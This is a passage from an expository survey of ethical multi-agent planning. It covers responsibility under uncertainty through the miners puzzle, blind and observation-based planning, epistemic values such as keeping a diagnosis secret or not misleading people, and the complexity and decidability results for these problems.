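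De Giacomo and colleagues argue that inexcusable passive responsibility is the most useful of the three notions for choosing a policy. An agent can always avoid it, and a best-effort policy is dominant if any dominant policy exists and winning if any winning policy exists. It is also the hardest to check. Testing whether a given policy is best-effort can take time that grows doubly exponentially, as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, with the length n of the value's formula. For dominant and winning policies, the test is PSPACE-complete in the length of the formula. All three tests are doubly exponential in the size of the description of what the environment may do, but polynomial in the size of the policy. Constructing a policy that avoids responsibility is complete for doubly exponential time (2EXPTIME). 2EXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, while PSPACE-complete problems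 are only widely believed to have none.

Best-effort policies have another advantage over a plan fixed in advance. According to *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025), if the environment's behavior makes it possible to guarantee a goal that the agent could not guarantee at the start, a best-effort policy will achieve it. For example, if emptying the bins becomes Anna's only goal and Ben moves away from them for good, a best-effort policy will get them emptied.

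Anna cannot use these results to decide how to trade one task against another. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) addresses that problem for an agent that may be unable to guarantee all its goals, using an example with five goals of equal value. Users give each goal a numerical weight, and the method constructs policies that optimise the total value achieved. Grandi and colleagues avoided weights so that many minor values could not outweigh a major one, but suitable weights can also prevent this. If equality counts for 1, property for 2 and each child's subsistence for 4, the totals rank Rob's histories in the same order as the quantitative lexicographic comparison, because each value weighs more than all the lower-level values combined.

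## Planning without full knowledge of the situation

The agents so far have sometimes been unsure what others will do, but they have always known the situation they start from. In a well-known example from moral philosophy, the rescuers lack that knowledge. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, A or B, and the rescuers do not know which. Flood water is rising, and there are only enough sandbags to block one shaft. If the rescuers block the miners' shaft, all ten survive. If they block the empty one, all the water flows to the miners and drowns them. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the lowest miner drowns.

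To give this problem to an ethical planner, let the value base have a single level with ten values, one for each miner's survival. There is one agent and every action is deterministic. The only new feature is that there are two *possible starting states*, which the agent cannot tell apart, so each plan has two possible histories:

| Plan | Survivors if the miners are in A | Survivors if they are in B | Expected number at even odds | Greatest regret |
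|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

Regret is again how far a plan falls short of the best plan for the actual state. Blocking neither shaft has the best worst case, the highest expected number saved and the lowest regret. Only an optimist, who compares plans by their best cases, would block a shaft. Non-dominance rules out none of the plans, because each does better than each of the others in at least one state.

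Blocking neither is not the best plan in either state, so a planner that found the best plan for each possible state, and then chose among those plans, would consider only "block A" and "block B". To handle incomplete information, a planner therefore has to judge every plan across all the states together, and running a perfect-information planner once per state is not enough.

These criteria can also disagree. If the miners are 95% likely to be in A, blocking A saves 9.5 of them on average, so it is the better choice by expected number of survivors. The worst-case and regret criteria ignore the odds and still favour blocking neither shaft. They would do so even if blocking neither saved only one miner, although at even odds guessing would then save five on average.

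The choice of formulas also matters. If a single value, "all ten miners survive", replaced the ten values, blocking neither would violate it in both states, while blocking A would violate it in only one. Blocking neither would then be dominated, and a planner using that value base would risk ten lives to avoid one certain death.

### What the rescuers ought to do

*Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) takes the miners case from unpublished work by Derek Parfit, who credits Donald Regan's book *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* (1980). Frank Jackson discussed a similar case in 1991, in which a doctor can prescribe a drug that partly relieves a patient's complaint or gamble on one of two others, one of which would cure the patient completely while the other would be fatal.

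The case puzzles philosophers because it seems obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither A nor B, yet an argument that seems valid leads to a conflicting conclusion. If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A. If the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other, so either the rescuers ought to block A or they ought to block B.

*Objectivists* accept the argument's conclusion. They hold that an agent ought to do whatever is best in light of all the facts, known and unknown. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that nobody can use this "ought" to make a decision, because people never have all the facts when they decide what to do. G. E. Moore had suggested that people can be justified in saying that they ought to do something if it is probably the best option. That does not help the rescuers, who know for certain that blocking neither is not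 the best option. Following Moore's suggestion could also lead a driver to speed through a blind country crossroads because there is probably no car coming, which would be wrong.

If the danger at the crossroads were a puddle instead of a collision, the driver's decision could change even though the odds and the ranking of the outcomes stayed the same. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, whom Kolodny and MacFarlane quote, concludes that agents need to know how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. This is awkward for lexicographic planners. They can measure differences within one level by counting survivors, but their ordering doesn't specify how large a loss at level 1 is compared with a gain at level 2.

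*Subjectivists* hold that an agent ought to do what is best in light of what the agent knows, so the rescuers ought to block neither. This view has trouble explaining advice. Someone who knows that the miners are in A might tell the rescuers, "No, you ought to block A." The adviser seems to disagree with the rescuers and to be right, but if "ought" depended only on what the rescuers know, they would already be correct that they ought to block neither.

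Kolodny and MacFarlane reject *modus ponens*, the rule for inferring "q" from "p" and "if p, then q", for conditionals of this kind. One alternative is to distinguish an objective and a subjective sense of "ought", but then the adviser and the rescuers are talking past each other. Kolodny and MacFarlane also argue that two senses would not be enough. In their example, an adviser does not know where the miners are but knows that the water will hit shaft A harder. If both shafts are open, a clay wall will collapse and seal A, and B will flood. If the rescuers block A, the sandbags will eventually give way and half the water will enter each shaft. Blocking A is now the way to save nine miners for certain. This advice is based on more than the rescuers know but less than all the facts, so it would need a third sense of "ought", and similar cases would need more.

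A planner's designer can leave the meaning of "ought" open but has to decide which information the planner uses to rank plans. The adviser who knows where the miners are rules out a possible starting state, and the adviser who knows about the clay corrects the action theory. A rescuer who suspected weak clay could treat it as another unknown fact about the starting state and let the effects of the sandbags depend on it, but this works only for possibilities that someone has thought to include.

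In a more recent version of the puzzle, the rescuers reason that, whichever shaft they objectively ought to block, they objectively ought to block *a* shaft. They could know this and still be wrong to block one. *Monotonicity and inadvisable oughts* (2020) rejects the step from "they ought to block A" to "they ought to block a shaft", because one way of blocking a shaft would kill everyone. Formal planners avoid this problem because their plans always specify which shaft to block.

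### A model with possible starting states

*Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* drops the assumption of perfect information. Its planning domain consists of an action theory γ, the actual starting state s₀ and, for each agent i, a set Sᵢ of starting states that i considers possible. Every agent knows the action theory, and Sᵢ always contains the actual state, so an agent may be unsure of the starting state but never rules out the true one. Because the sets don't include probabilities, an agent can use them to calculate worst cases and regrets, but not probability-weighted averages.

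A list of the propositions that each agent can see would be a more compact model, but a less expressive one. Suppose "the miners are in A" and "the miners are in B" are separate propositions and the rescuers can see neither. The list would then allow four possible states, including one with miners in both shafts and one with miners in neither. A set of states can contain exactly the two that the rescuers consider possible, but it can get large, since 20 independent unknown facts produce over a million states.

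The paper's example is the two-car junction from the previous section, except that the first car does not know whether the second has already crossed. If the second has, no collision is possible and the first car can safely go.

Even when the road is clear, a driver who doesn't know whether the second car has gone faces the earlier choice between risking responsibility for a collision and never crossing. If the driver knew the car had gone, they could guarantee crossing without a collision.

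In the model, the choice is the same however unlikely it is that the second car is still there, whether the crossroads gets one other car a day or one every minute. The paper acknowledges that it would be more intuitive to hold agents responsible only for outcomes that were reasonably likely from their point of view, which would require adding probability or plausibility to the model.

### Responsibility with and without knowledge

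In this model, responsibility has a *causal* and an *agentive* form. Causal responsibility depends only on the actual starting state and what the agents do. Agentive responsibility also requires the agent to know that its actions will, or in some cases may, lead to the outcome. An agent has agentive active responsibility if it is actively responsible and its plan would have guaranteed the outcome from every state in Sᵢ.

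Passive responsibility requires only that the agent considered the outcome possible. The agent always meets this condition because Sᵢ contains the actual state, so the causal and agentive forms are the same. They are also the same for contributive responsibility, the kind that each of the three men at the cliff bore.

Applied to the miners, the definitions give a strange result:

| Value | Plan | Anticipates passive responsibility for violating it | Anticipates agentive active responsibility for violating it |
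|---|---|---|---|
| All ten survive | Block one shaft | yes | no |
| All ten survive | Block neither | yes | yes |
| At least nine survive | Block one shaft | yes | no |
| At least nine survive | Block neither | no | no |

Rescuers who block neither shaft know that someone will die, and they could have prevented it in the actual starting state, so they bear agentive active responsibility for the death. Rescuers who block the wrong shaft cause ten deaths, but they bear no agentive active responsibility for them because their plan would have saved everyone if the starting state had been the other one.

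The paper recommends avoiding plans that carry agentive active responsibility for violating a value. It proves that a plan without this responsibility always exists and suggests that this could be a step towards provably safe planning agents. For the value "all ten survive", however, only the two gambles avoid this responsibility.

Passive responsibility is a better guide if the values are well chosen. For example, blocking neither shaft is the only plan that doesn't risk passive responsibility for violating the value "at least nine survive". If each miner's survival is a separate value, blocking neither risks passive responsibility for one death and blocking a shaft risks it for ten, which matches the ranking by regret.

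The excuses that Parker and colleagues defined for agents with several values work less well here. Suppose the rescuers block A, the miners turn out to be in B, and an accuser says the rescuers should have left both shafts open. The rescuers have a weak excuse, because their plan would have saved one more miner if the miners had been in A. They have no strong excuse, because that possible gain of one life is smaller than the actual loss of nine. The strong excuse gives the more intuitive verdict in this case, but Parker and colleagues rejected it because it can lead to circular preferences.

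Another approach is to blame agents only for what they knew how to prevent. According to *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, Naumov and Tao consider an agent blameworthy for an outcome only if some action would have prevented it in every state the agent considered possible. No action was certain to save all ten miners, so rescuers who block neither shaft are not to blame for the one death. Rescuers who guess wrongly are to blame for saving fewer than nine, because blocking neither shaft would have prevented that wherever the miners were.

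*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) describes a similar requirement for plans with several steps. The agent must have had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome and known what it was. Researchers usually express this by requiring the strategy to prescribe the same action in situations the agent cannot tell apart. According to the paper, substituting such strategies into its definition of responsibility does not fully capture the intuition. One complication is that agents may forget what they know or have to disregard it, as when a hiring committee must ignore certain information.

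### Wilful ignorance

When an agent knows less, Sᵢ contains more states. Under these definitions, an agent anticipates passive responsibility if its plan could leave it responsible from at least one state in Sᵢ. Adding states to Sᵢ doesn't remove any already there, so knowing less can create anticipated passive responsibility but cannot remove it.

Agentive active responsibility works the other way, because the plan must guarantee the outcome from every state in Sᵢ. With the plan and the actual state fixed, adding a state to Sᵢ can break that guarantee but cannot create it. If a rescuer knows that the ten miners are in B and blocks A, he bears agentive active responsibility for their deaths. If he had avoided finding out where they were, blocking A would still have killed all ten, but he would not bear agentive active responsibility for it.

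A robot that tried to avoid only agentive active responsibility could therefore have a reason to avoid learning more about its situation. Trying to avoid passive responsibility would instead give it a reason to learn more, since more knowledge can only reduce the passive responsibility that a given plan risks. The paper treats agentive responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. This does not fully excuse the rescuer who avoided finding out, because his passive responsibility counts as agentive.

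In the model, he is still no different from someone who had no chance to look, because the set Sᵢ is fixed at the start and an agent's plan cannot include looking.

### Coordination between agents who know different things

The coordination theorem from the previous section holds even when the agents are unsure of the starting state. If none of them anticipates passive responsibility for missing a goal, they achieve the goal whenever it is achievable from the actual starting state.

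The agents can differ in which states they consider possible, as long as each includes the actual state. If the goal fails when it was achievable, at least one agent could have ended up passively responsible, starting from the actual state. That agent considered the actual state possible, so it anticipated the responsibility. This step of the proof would fail if agents could mistakenly rule out the actual state.

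*Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* gives the example of a junction with more than two cars. No driver can guarantee that there will be no collision, since two other cars could always hit each other. Each driver can avoid responsibility for a collision by not moving, and if every driver does this, there will be no collision.

The theorem does not apply to many ordinary coordination problems. Suppose two people in separate rooms each have a red and a green button, and a door opens only if both press the same colour. If one presses red, the other may press green, and then the first could have opened the door by pressing green as well. Pressing green or pressing nothing carries the same risk, because the other person might press a button that the first did not. Every plan therefore anticipates passive responsibility for the closed door, so no joint plan satisfies the theorem's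 condition, although two of them would open the door.

In the miners case, even a single agent has no plan that avoids anticipated passive responsibility for failing to save all ten, although one plan would save them. A single agent who knows the starting state and can achieve a goal can always avoid this responsibility by choosing a plan that achieves the goal.

Inexcusable passive responsibility, which De Giacomo and colleagues prefer, is always avoidable. Each person at the buttons can avoid it by pressing either colour, since each colour succeeds in a case where the other fails. Pressing nothing is inexcusable because it never succeeds. However, the coordination theorem does not hold for this weaker standard. If one person presses red and the other presses green, both have an excuse, but the door stays shut.

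### The cost of checking responsibility

Uncertainty about the starting state adds little to the difficulty of checking a given plan for responsibility. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* gives these results:

| Responsibility | Attributing it after the event | Anticipating it |
|---|---|---|
| Active | in P with two NP queries | in Δ₂ᴾ |
| Passive | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Contributive | in Σ₂ᴾ | NP-complete |
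| Agentive active | in Δ₂ᴾ | in Δ₂ᴾ |

Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it has a subroutine that instantly answers questions in NP. Σ₂ᴾ contains the problems for which such an algorithm can check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. Entries marked "in" are upper bounds, so those problems may be easier.

For passive responsibility, the short proof of a "yes" must now also include a possible starting state. For agentive active responsibility, the algorithm checks every state in the list separately. Contributive responsibility may be easier to anticipate than to attribute, because attributing it can require searching through the possible groups of agents, whereas anticipating it is equivalent to anticipating passive responsibility.

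Grandi and colleagues had PSPACE-complete results for blame in 2023 because their model allowed much longer plans, not because of any difference in information.

### Blind plans and plans that use observations

The plans in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* are fixed sequences of actions, and agents observe nothing while carrying them out. At the junction, the first car would do better with a policy of waiting for one step and then moving only if the second car has crossed. It would never collide, and it would get across whenever the second car had crossed by then. It might still be passively responsible for not crossing if the second car never moved, but it would not be actively responsible.

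In planning research, a *conformant* plan must work without observations, and a *contingent* plan branches on them. *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (2019) defines a conformant problem by its variables, the conditions the starting state must satisfy, the available actions and the goal. A contingent problem also has a *sensor model*, which specifies what the agent may observe in each state after each action.

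In both cases the planner tracks a *belief state*, the set of states that are still possible. An action changes every state in the set, and an observation removes the states that do not fit it. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011) presents an algorithm that searches belief states backwards from the goal. The algorithm returns a shortest blind plan if there is one and otherwise reports failure. The paper describes planning with limited observations as a search through belief states too.

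Sometimes a blind plan is enough. Suppose Rob has toy 1, and toy 2 is either in his cupboard or already with Beth, while both children do nothing. He can give toy 1 to Adam and then try to give toy 2 to Beth. If she already has it, the second action fails and changes nothing, so she ends up with toy 2 either way. The plan satisfies subsistence, property and equality without Rob finding out where toy 2 was.

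Now suppose Rob has toy 1 and the children are asleep in a dark room. Toy 2 is on one of their beds, but he does not know whose. If he gives toy 1 to either child, the other may be left with nothing. He can make sure that both children have a toy by trying to move toy 2 from Adam to Beth and then giving toy 1 to Adam. But this violates property whichever bed the toy was on, because the formula forbids even a failed attempt to take a toy. If Rob could see, he would give toy 1 to the child without a toy and satisfy all three values.

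Finding a blind plan is much harder than finding a plan from a known start. With n propositions there are 2ⁿ states, and a belief state can be any non-empty set of them. Ten propositions give 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ − 1 belief states. The standard results for deciding whether some plan is certain to reach a goal are:

| Starting state | Observations | Actions | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | unnecessary | deterministic | PSPACE-complete |
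| Unknown | none | deterministic or not | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Unknown | partial | deterministic | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Unknown | partial | nondeterministic | 2EXPTIME-complete |

EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. It is provably larger than PSPACE, so not knowing the starting state makes planning harder in the worst case. According to *A Dynamic Epistemic Framework for Conformant Planning* (2016), the EXPSPACE result applies when problem size is measured by the number of state variables. If the input instead lists every state and transition, blind planning is in PSPACE, because a belief state then takes only one bit per listed state.

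Contingent planning is at least as hard as blind planning, because a contingent planner's sensors may be useless. When actions are deterministic, the two problems are in the same complexity class. Deterministic actions never increase the number of possible states, and every informative observation splits the set of possible states into smaller ones, so an algorithm can explore the branches one after another within exponential memory. This argument doesn't apply to nondeterministic actions, which can make the set grow again. Jussi Rintanen proved the 2EXPTIME result for that case in 2004.

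### When it is worth looking first

If looking violates no values, a single agent never does worse by being able to look, because it can ignore what it sees and follow the best plan it could have made without looking. If looking does violate some values, a lexicographic planner compares them with the values that looking would save.

Suppose Rob can switch on the light to look, but this wakes the children, and the value base includes letting them sleep. Looking saves property, which is at level 2. Rob should look if sleep is at level 3, and move toy 2 in the dark if sleep is at level 1. If sleep is at level 2, each plan violates one value at that level, so the plans tie in the quantitative ordering and are incomparable in the qualitative one.

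In the miners case, the benefit of looking and the harm from the delay are both measured in lives. If the rescuers find out where the miners are before anyone drowns, they save all ten. If one miner drowns during the delay, looking is no better than blocking neither shaft, which saves nine, and if two drown, it is worse. Looking would be worth much more if the rescuers did not have the safe option of leaving both shafts open. A blind guess saves five miners on average, so they could lose up to four during the delay and still save more than by guessing.

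The reliability of the information also matters. Suppose the rescuers hear tapping that points to the right shaft with probability q. If they block the shaft it points to, they save 10q miners on average, which is better than the nine they save by leaving both shafts open only if q is above 0.9. A clue that is right 80% of the time is evidence, but rescuers who want to save the most miners on average should still leave both shafts open. A planner that goes by the worst case would leave both open unless the clue were certain.

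People can be blamed for not looking if looking is one of their available actions. If looking has no drawbacks, the policy "look, then block the miners' shaft" saves all ten miners whichever shaft they are in, and it dominates every plan that doesn't include looking. Rescuers who choose not to look have no excuse for any death that follows, including the single death if they block neither shaft. They also meet the stricter condition of knowing how to prevent the death, because the policy begins with the same action wherever the miners are.

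## Values about what people know and believe

The rescuers at the mine needed information only to save lives, but some values concern knowledge itself. A hospital robot may have to keep a patient's diagnosis from visitors, make sure the patient knows the right dose, and avoid misleading anyone. To express such values, Grandi and colleagues want to extend LTLf with *epistemic operators*, which describe what agents know or believe. They have in mind systems such as ChatGPT, whose ethical violations mostly consist of misleading users or revealing sensitive information.

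### Why the original language is not enough

Suppose a robot carries a packet of epilepsy drugs to a patient named Paul while a visitor named Vera watches. Vera learns Paul's diagnosis if she knows what the drug treats, but otherwise she learns only that he takes some medicine. The robot's actions and the packet's position are the same in both cases.

LTLf formulas describe only states and actions, so two histories with the same states and actions satisfy the same formulas and rank as equal. "Vera does not learn the diagnosis" is true in one case and false in the other, so no formula about the physical facts and actions can express it.

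A programmer could ban carrying the packet openly. But the ban would apply even when Vera cannot recognise the drug, and it would not cover other ways she could find out, such as reading the robot's screen. The programmer could instead add "Vera knows the diagnosis" to the list of propositions, but would then have to specify by hand how every action affects it. The logic would also allow a state in which Vera "knows" that Paul has epilepsy when he does not.

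### The knowledge operator

In epistemic logic, Kᵢ φ means that agent i knows that φ. Each agent has a relation that links the *possible worlds* (complete ways things could be) that the agent cannot tell apart. Kᵢ φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world that i's relation links to it.

Let d stand for "Paul has epilepsy". If Vera thinks that Paul has either epilepsy or migraine, she cannot tell a world where d is true from one where it is false. Kᵥ d is therefore false, even though d is true. Operators can also be nested. For example, Kₚ ¬Kᵥ d means that Paul knows that Vera does not know he has epilepsy.

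The belief operator Bᵢ works in the same way, but the worlds an agent considers possible need not include the actual one. As Fabiano (2021), in *Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning*, explains, an agent can believe something false but cannot know it. With both operators, a value base could contain formulas such as these:

| Value | Formula |
|---|---|
| Vera never learns the diagnosis | G ¬Kᵥ d |
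| At the end, Paul knows that φ (for example, what his dose is) | FG Kₚ φ |
| Vera never has a false belief that φ | G ¬(Bᵥ φ ∧ ¬φ) |
| The robot never says φ without believing it | G ¬(do(robot, say φ) ∧ ¬Bᵣ φ) |

The last two formulas distinguish misleading from lying. The robot lies without misleading Vera if she recognizes the lie, and it misleads her without lying if a true but selective remark leads her to a wrong conclusion.

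The third formula is too strict as a rule against misleading people, because false beliefs the robot did not cause also violate it. If Vera has a false belief from the start, every history violates the value, so the value no longer helps the robot choose. A better version would forbid only the change from not having a false belief to having one. The first formula has the same problem if Vera already knows the diagnosis.

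### How actions change knowledge

To evaluate these formulas, a planner has to track what each agent can tell apart as well as the physical facts. Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, shows how to do this with *dynamic epistemic logic*, which has a counterpart for each part of classical planning:

1. An *epistemic state* consists of a set of worlds, a relation for each agent and a mark on the actual world.
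2. An *epistemic action* consists of one or more events that might be taking place. Each event has a precondition and effects, and each agent has a relation that links the events it cannot tell apart.
3. The *product update* gives the next epistemic state. It pairs each world with every event whose precondition is true there, and applies the event's effects. An agent cannot tell two of these pairs apart if it could tell apart neither the two worlds nor the two events.
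4. The *goal* is a formula that may contain knowledge operators.

In Bolander's example, a father wants to collect and wrap a birthday present without his daughter finding out that he has it. People see only what happens where they are, so if the daughter is at home, the father has to wrap the present at the post office.

### Fetching medicine without revealing a diagnosis

Paul has epilepsy and does not yet have his medicine. Let h stand for "Paul has his medicine". Paul and the robot know the diagnosis, but Vera considers two worlds possible:

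- w₁, the actual world: Paul has epilepsy and no medicine (d, ¬h).
- w₂: Paul has migraine and no medicine (¬d, ¬h).

A delivery could be either of two events. In e₁, with precondition d, the robot brings the epilepsy drug. In e₂, with precondition ¬d, it brings the migraine drug. Both events make h true. The update keeps only two of the four possible pairs, (w₁, e₁) and (w₂, e₂), because the robot always brings the drug that fits the illness.

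If the robot carries the drug openly and Vera recognises it, she can tell e₁ from e₂, so the link between her two worlds disappears and she knows that Paul has epilepsy. If the robot uses a closed bag, she can't tell the events apart, so the link remains. She then knows that Paul has his medicine but not what it is for. The physical facts at the actual world, d and h, are the same in both cases.

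The robot could also deliver the medicine while Vera is out of the room and suspects nothing. Bolander models such *private actions* by adding an event in which nothing happens, and everyone who misses the action believes that this event took place. Delivering the medicine this way also keeps the diagnosis secret, but Vera now falsely believes that Paul has no medicine.

| Plan | Paul has his medicine | Diagnosis stays secret | Vera has no false belief about the medicine |
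|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver openly | yes | no | yes |
| Deliver in a closed bag | yes | yes | yes |
| Deliver while Vera is away | yes | yes | no |
| Do nothing | no | yes | yes |

Delivering the medicine in the closed bag satisfies all three values, so it is the best plan under any ranking. If the robot has no bag and delivering the medicine ranks first, the choice between the other two deliveries depends on whether secrecy ranks above avoiding false beliefs.

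The bag hides the diagnosis only if the robot would also have used it for the migraine drug. Suppose the robot uses bags only for epilepsy drugs, and Vera knows this. Then when she sees a bag, she can rule out e₂, so the update eliminates w₂ and she learns the diagnosis. What an observer learns from an action depends on what the robot would have done in other circumstances, so a robot may have to bag drugs that don't need to be kept secret to protect the ones that do.

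### A logic of knowledge, values and preferences

*A Logic of Evaluation* (Lorini, 2021), which predates the multi-agent planning papers, combines knowledge and values in a single logic. Alongside the knowledge operator Kᵢ, it has an operator Vᵢ φ, "agent i considers φ valuable", and an operator for i's preferences. The preferences follow the qualitative ordering with only one level, and the agent compares only worlds it considers possible. V can apply to any formula, including one about knowledge. For example, Vᵣ ¬Kᵥ d means that the robot values Vera's not knowing the diagnosis.

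In this logic, an agent can value something without valuing everything it implies. In one of Lorini's examples, Mary thinks that children should return to school with masks and social distancing, which does not commit her to thinking that they should return even without these measures. Similarly, a hospital can value a patient learning a diagnosis with a doctor present without valuing the patient learning it regardless of the circumstances.

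However, if an agent knows that two statements are true in exactly the same worlds, it cannot value one without valuing the other. Suppose the robot knows that Vera will learn the diagnosis if and only if she sees the label. Then valuing her ignorance of the diagnosis is equivalent to valuing a physical fact, that she does not see the label. The robot can replace the first value with the second only while it knows how Vera would interpret what she sees.

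Lorini proves that a list of axioms captures exactly the valid formulas of the logic. Lorini also defines value adoption, after which an agent no longer considers any world that violates the new value at least as good as one that satisfies it. If a robot that values only delivery also adopts secrecy, open delivery is no longer better than doing nothing. The two options become incomparable because each satisfies a value that the other violates. Lorini leaves priorities between values to future work, and the logic describes evaluations of worlds rather than plans.

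### Epistemic side effects

People who program robots often forget to specify what others should know. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic side effect as a change to agents' knowledge or beliefs that is not an explicit part of the objective. A robot can create a false belief without saying anything, for example by moving an object when nobody is looking. It can also leave people ignorant of where things are, or cause harm by revealing something true, such as plans for a surprise party.

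Their experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A robot prepares a meal in a simulated kitchen, and then a human comes in to do a task. The human cannot see into closed cupboards and did not see what the robot did. At the end of its task, the robot gets an extra reward that depends on how well the human can expect to do, given what the human has observed. Klassen and colleagues compare this robot with one that ignores the human and one that assumes the human can see everything. The table shows how many points the human loses because of the robot's behaviour:

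| Situation | Robot ignores the human | Robot assumes the human sees everything | Robot allows for what the human cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human wants dishes that the robot has used | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Human wants utensils that the robot has used | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Human wants dishes but checks only one cupboard | never finishes | 0 | 0 |
| A sign warns of a wet floor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A cupboard contains expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

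The third robot puts the dishes and utensils back where the human expects them, although it loses four points by doing so. It also walks around the warning sign, while the other two knock it over and the human assumes that the floor is dry. In the last case, the third robot closes the cupboard door. The other two leave it open, and the human sees the food, eats it and gets sick.

Klassen and colleagues wrote the human's possible policies by hand, so the experiments demonstrate the method but do not test it with real people. They acknowledge that the method discourages false beliefs only when those beliefs make the human do worse. It may fail to protect privacy for a similar reason, because Vera's own tasks may go just as well after she learns Paul's diagnosis. In the expired food case, the robot protects the human by hiding something, whereas a value such as "tell people about dangers" would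 favour a warning.

### The planner's ignorance and other people's

The kitchen robot can see everything, so it meets Grandi and colleagues' assumption of perfect information, but it still has to consider what the human does not know. The rescuers at the mine, by contrast, did not know where the miners were, but their values concerned only who survived. A planner may therefore need a model of its own ignorance, values about other people's knowledge, or both.

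The robot needs both if it does not know whether Vera can recognise epilepsy drugs. There are then two possible starting states with the same physical facts. Open delivery reveals the diagnosis in only one of them, and the robot can compare plans by worst case or regret as before. Asking Vera whether she recognises the drug would settle the matter, but asking might itself reveal the diagnosis.

The sets Sᵢ in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* represent each agent's ignorance, but the values in that model cannot refer to them.

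### A planner with preferences about beliefs

In *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, Klassen, Muise and McIlraith present what is, to their knowledge, the first working planner that takes account of preferences about beliefs. It creates an ordinary proposition for each belief, up to a fixed depth of nesting, and automatically works out how actions change these propositions. This automates the workaround of adding "Vera knows the diagnosis" to the list of propositions. The planner keeps the number of propositions manageable by excluding beliefs that one thing *or* another is true. It turns the preferences into action costs and passes the problem to a classical planner.

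In the experiments, the preferences favour one of four conditions: agents have true beliefs, have false beliefs, consider something possible, or believe it whether or not it is true. In one test problem, eight agents can move around and share secrets, truthfully or not. Without preferences, the planner found a seven-action plan that reached the eight goals. When it also had to give the agents as many true beliefs as possible, it found a 32-action plan that satisfied 60 of 128 preferences. No plan could satisfy more than 64, since half of the preferences contradict the other half. The search was limited to 30 seconds. In a similar problem with four goals, the planner satisfied only 37 preferences, which Klassen and colleagues know is not the best possible.

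The planner gives each preference a weight and checks it only in the final state, so it can handle "at the end, Paul knows his dose" but would need extra bookkeeping to ensure that a secret never comes out during the plan. The preferences also concern what the planner believes about other agents' beliefs. If it wrongly assumes that Vera can't recognise the drug, it may choose a plan that reveals the diagnosis.

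### When no algorithm can find a plan

Planning without observations is hard, but the number of belief states is finite, so an exhaustive search eventually ends. In dynamic epistemic logic, though, each update can create more worlds, and epistemic states may grow without limit. Whether any plan reaches a given goal is *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case. Bolander reports that this is true even with two agents and actions that change only what they know. Ethical planning has the same problem, because reaching the goal could be the planner's only value.

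Achilleos (2026) shows in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* that the problem remains undecidable even when preconditions also contain no nested knowledge operators. The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle known to be undecidable. The puzzle has several types of tile, each with one string of 0s and 1s on top and another below. The task is to determine whether some row of tiles, with repeats allowed, has the same complete string on top and below. In the planning version, the first actions add tiles by building two chains of worlds, one for each string. Later actions remove matching symbols from the ends of both chains. The plan succeeds only if both chains disappear entirely, so an algorithm for finding plans would also solve the puzzle.

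Several restrictions make the problem decidable again:

| Restriction | Result |
|---|---|
| Preconditions mention only physical facts | decidable |
| Preconditions mention only physical facts, and actions change only knowledge | PSPACE-complete |
| Only certain simple actions, such as public and private announcements | NP-complete |
| One agent, who always knows what it does not know | decidable |
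| If i knows that j knows φ, then j knows that i knows φ | decidable |

The first three results come from Bolander's survey and the fourth from Achilleos. *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* (2019) extends the results for physical preconditions and single agents to a richer language that can describe objects and the relations between them. The last restriction comes from *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (2023), which proves that this restriction limits the size of epistemic states.

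Some of these restrictions exclude cases that matter ethically. The medicine example satisfies the first restriction, since its preconditions are only d and ¬d, but honest speech violates it because in Bolander's model of a sincere answer, a speaker can say "yes" only if the speaker *knows* the answer is yes. The last restriction rules out some secrets, so a nurse could not, for instance, find out that Vera knows the diagnosis without Vera knowing that the nurse had found out.

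Limiting the length of plans also restores decidability. With finitely many actions and at most k steps, an algorithm can try every sequence, apply the updates and check the result. The fixed horizon that Grandi and colleagues use for individual plans would therefore be enough, but the search could still be enormous. If every action has m possible events, k steps can multiply the number of worlds by as much as mᵏ.

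## Ranking plans when actions can turn out in several ways

The planners so far assume deterministic actions. Now suppose that each time Rob tries to hand over a toy, there is a one in five chance that it slips and he still has it at the next step. The plan "give toy 1 to Adam, then give toy 2 to Beth" then has four possible histories, even if the children do nothing, and both children end up with a toy only 64% of the time.

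With four steps instead of two, Rob can try each gift twice. A second attempt does no harm if the first one worked, because a move fails when Rob no longer has the toy. This fixed sequence succeeds 92.2% of the time and fails only if the same toy slips twice. Rob does better with a policy of offering toy 1 until Adam has it and then offering toy 2 until Beth has it. The policy fails only if at least three of the four attempts slip, so it succeeds 97.3% of the time. It uses the same actions as the sequence but doesn't waste a step on a toy that has already arrived.

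### Guarantees without probabilities

Often nobody knows how likely each outcome is. *Fully observable non-deterministic* (FOND) planning gives each action a set of possible next states without probabilities, and the agent sees which one occurs. A *weak* policy reaches its goal in at least one possible history, and a *strong* policy reaches it in all of them. A *strong cyclic* policy may return to earlier states, and it is certain to reach the goal only if the environment is *fair*, meaning that if the agent performs the same action in the same state infinitely often, every possible result also occurs infinitely often.

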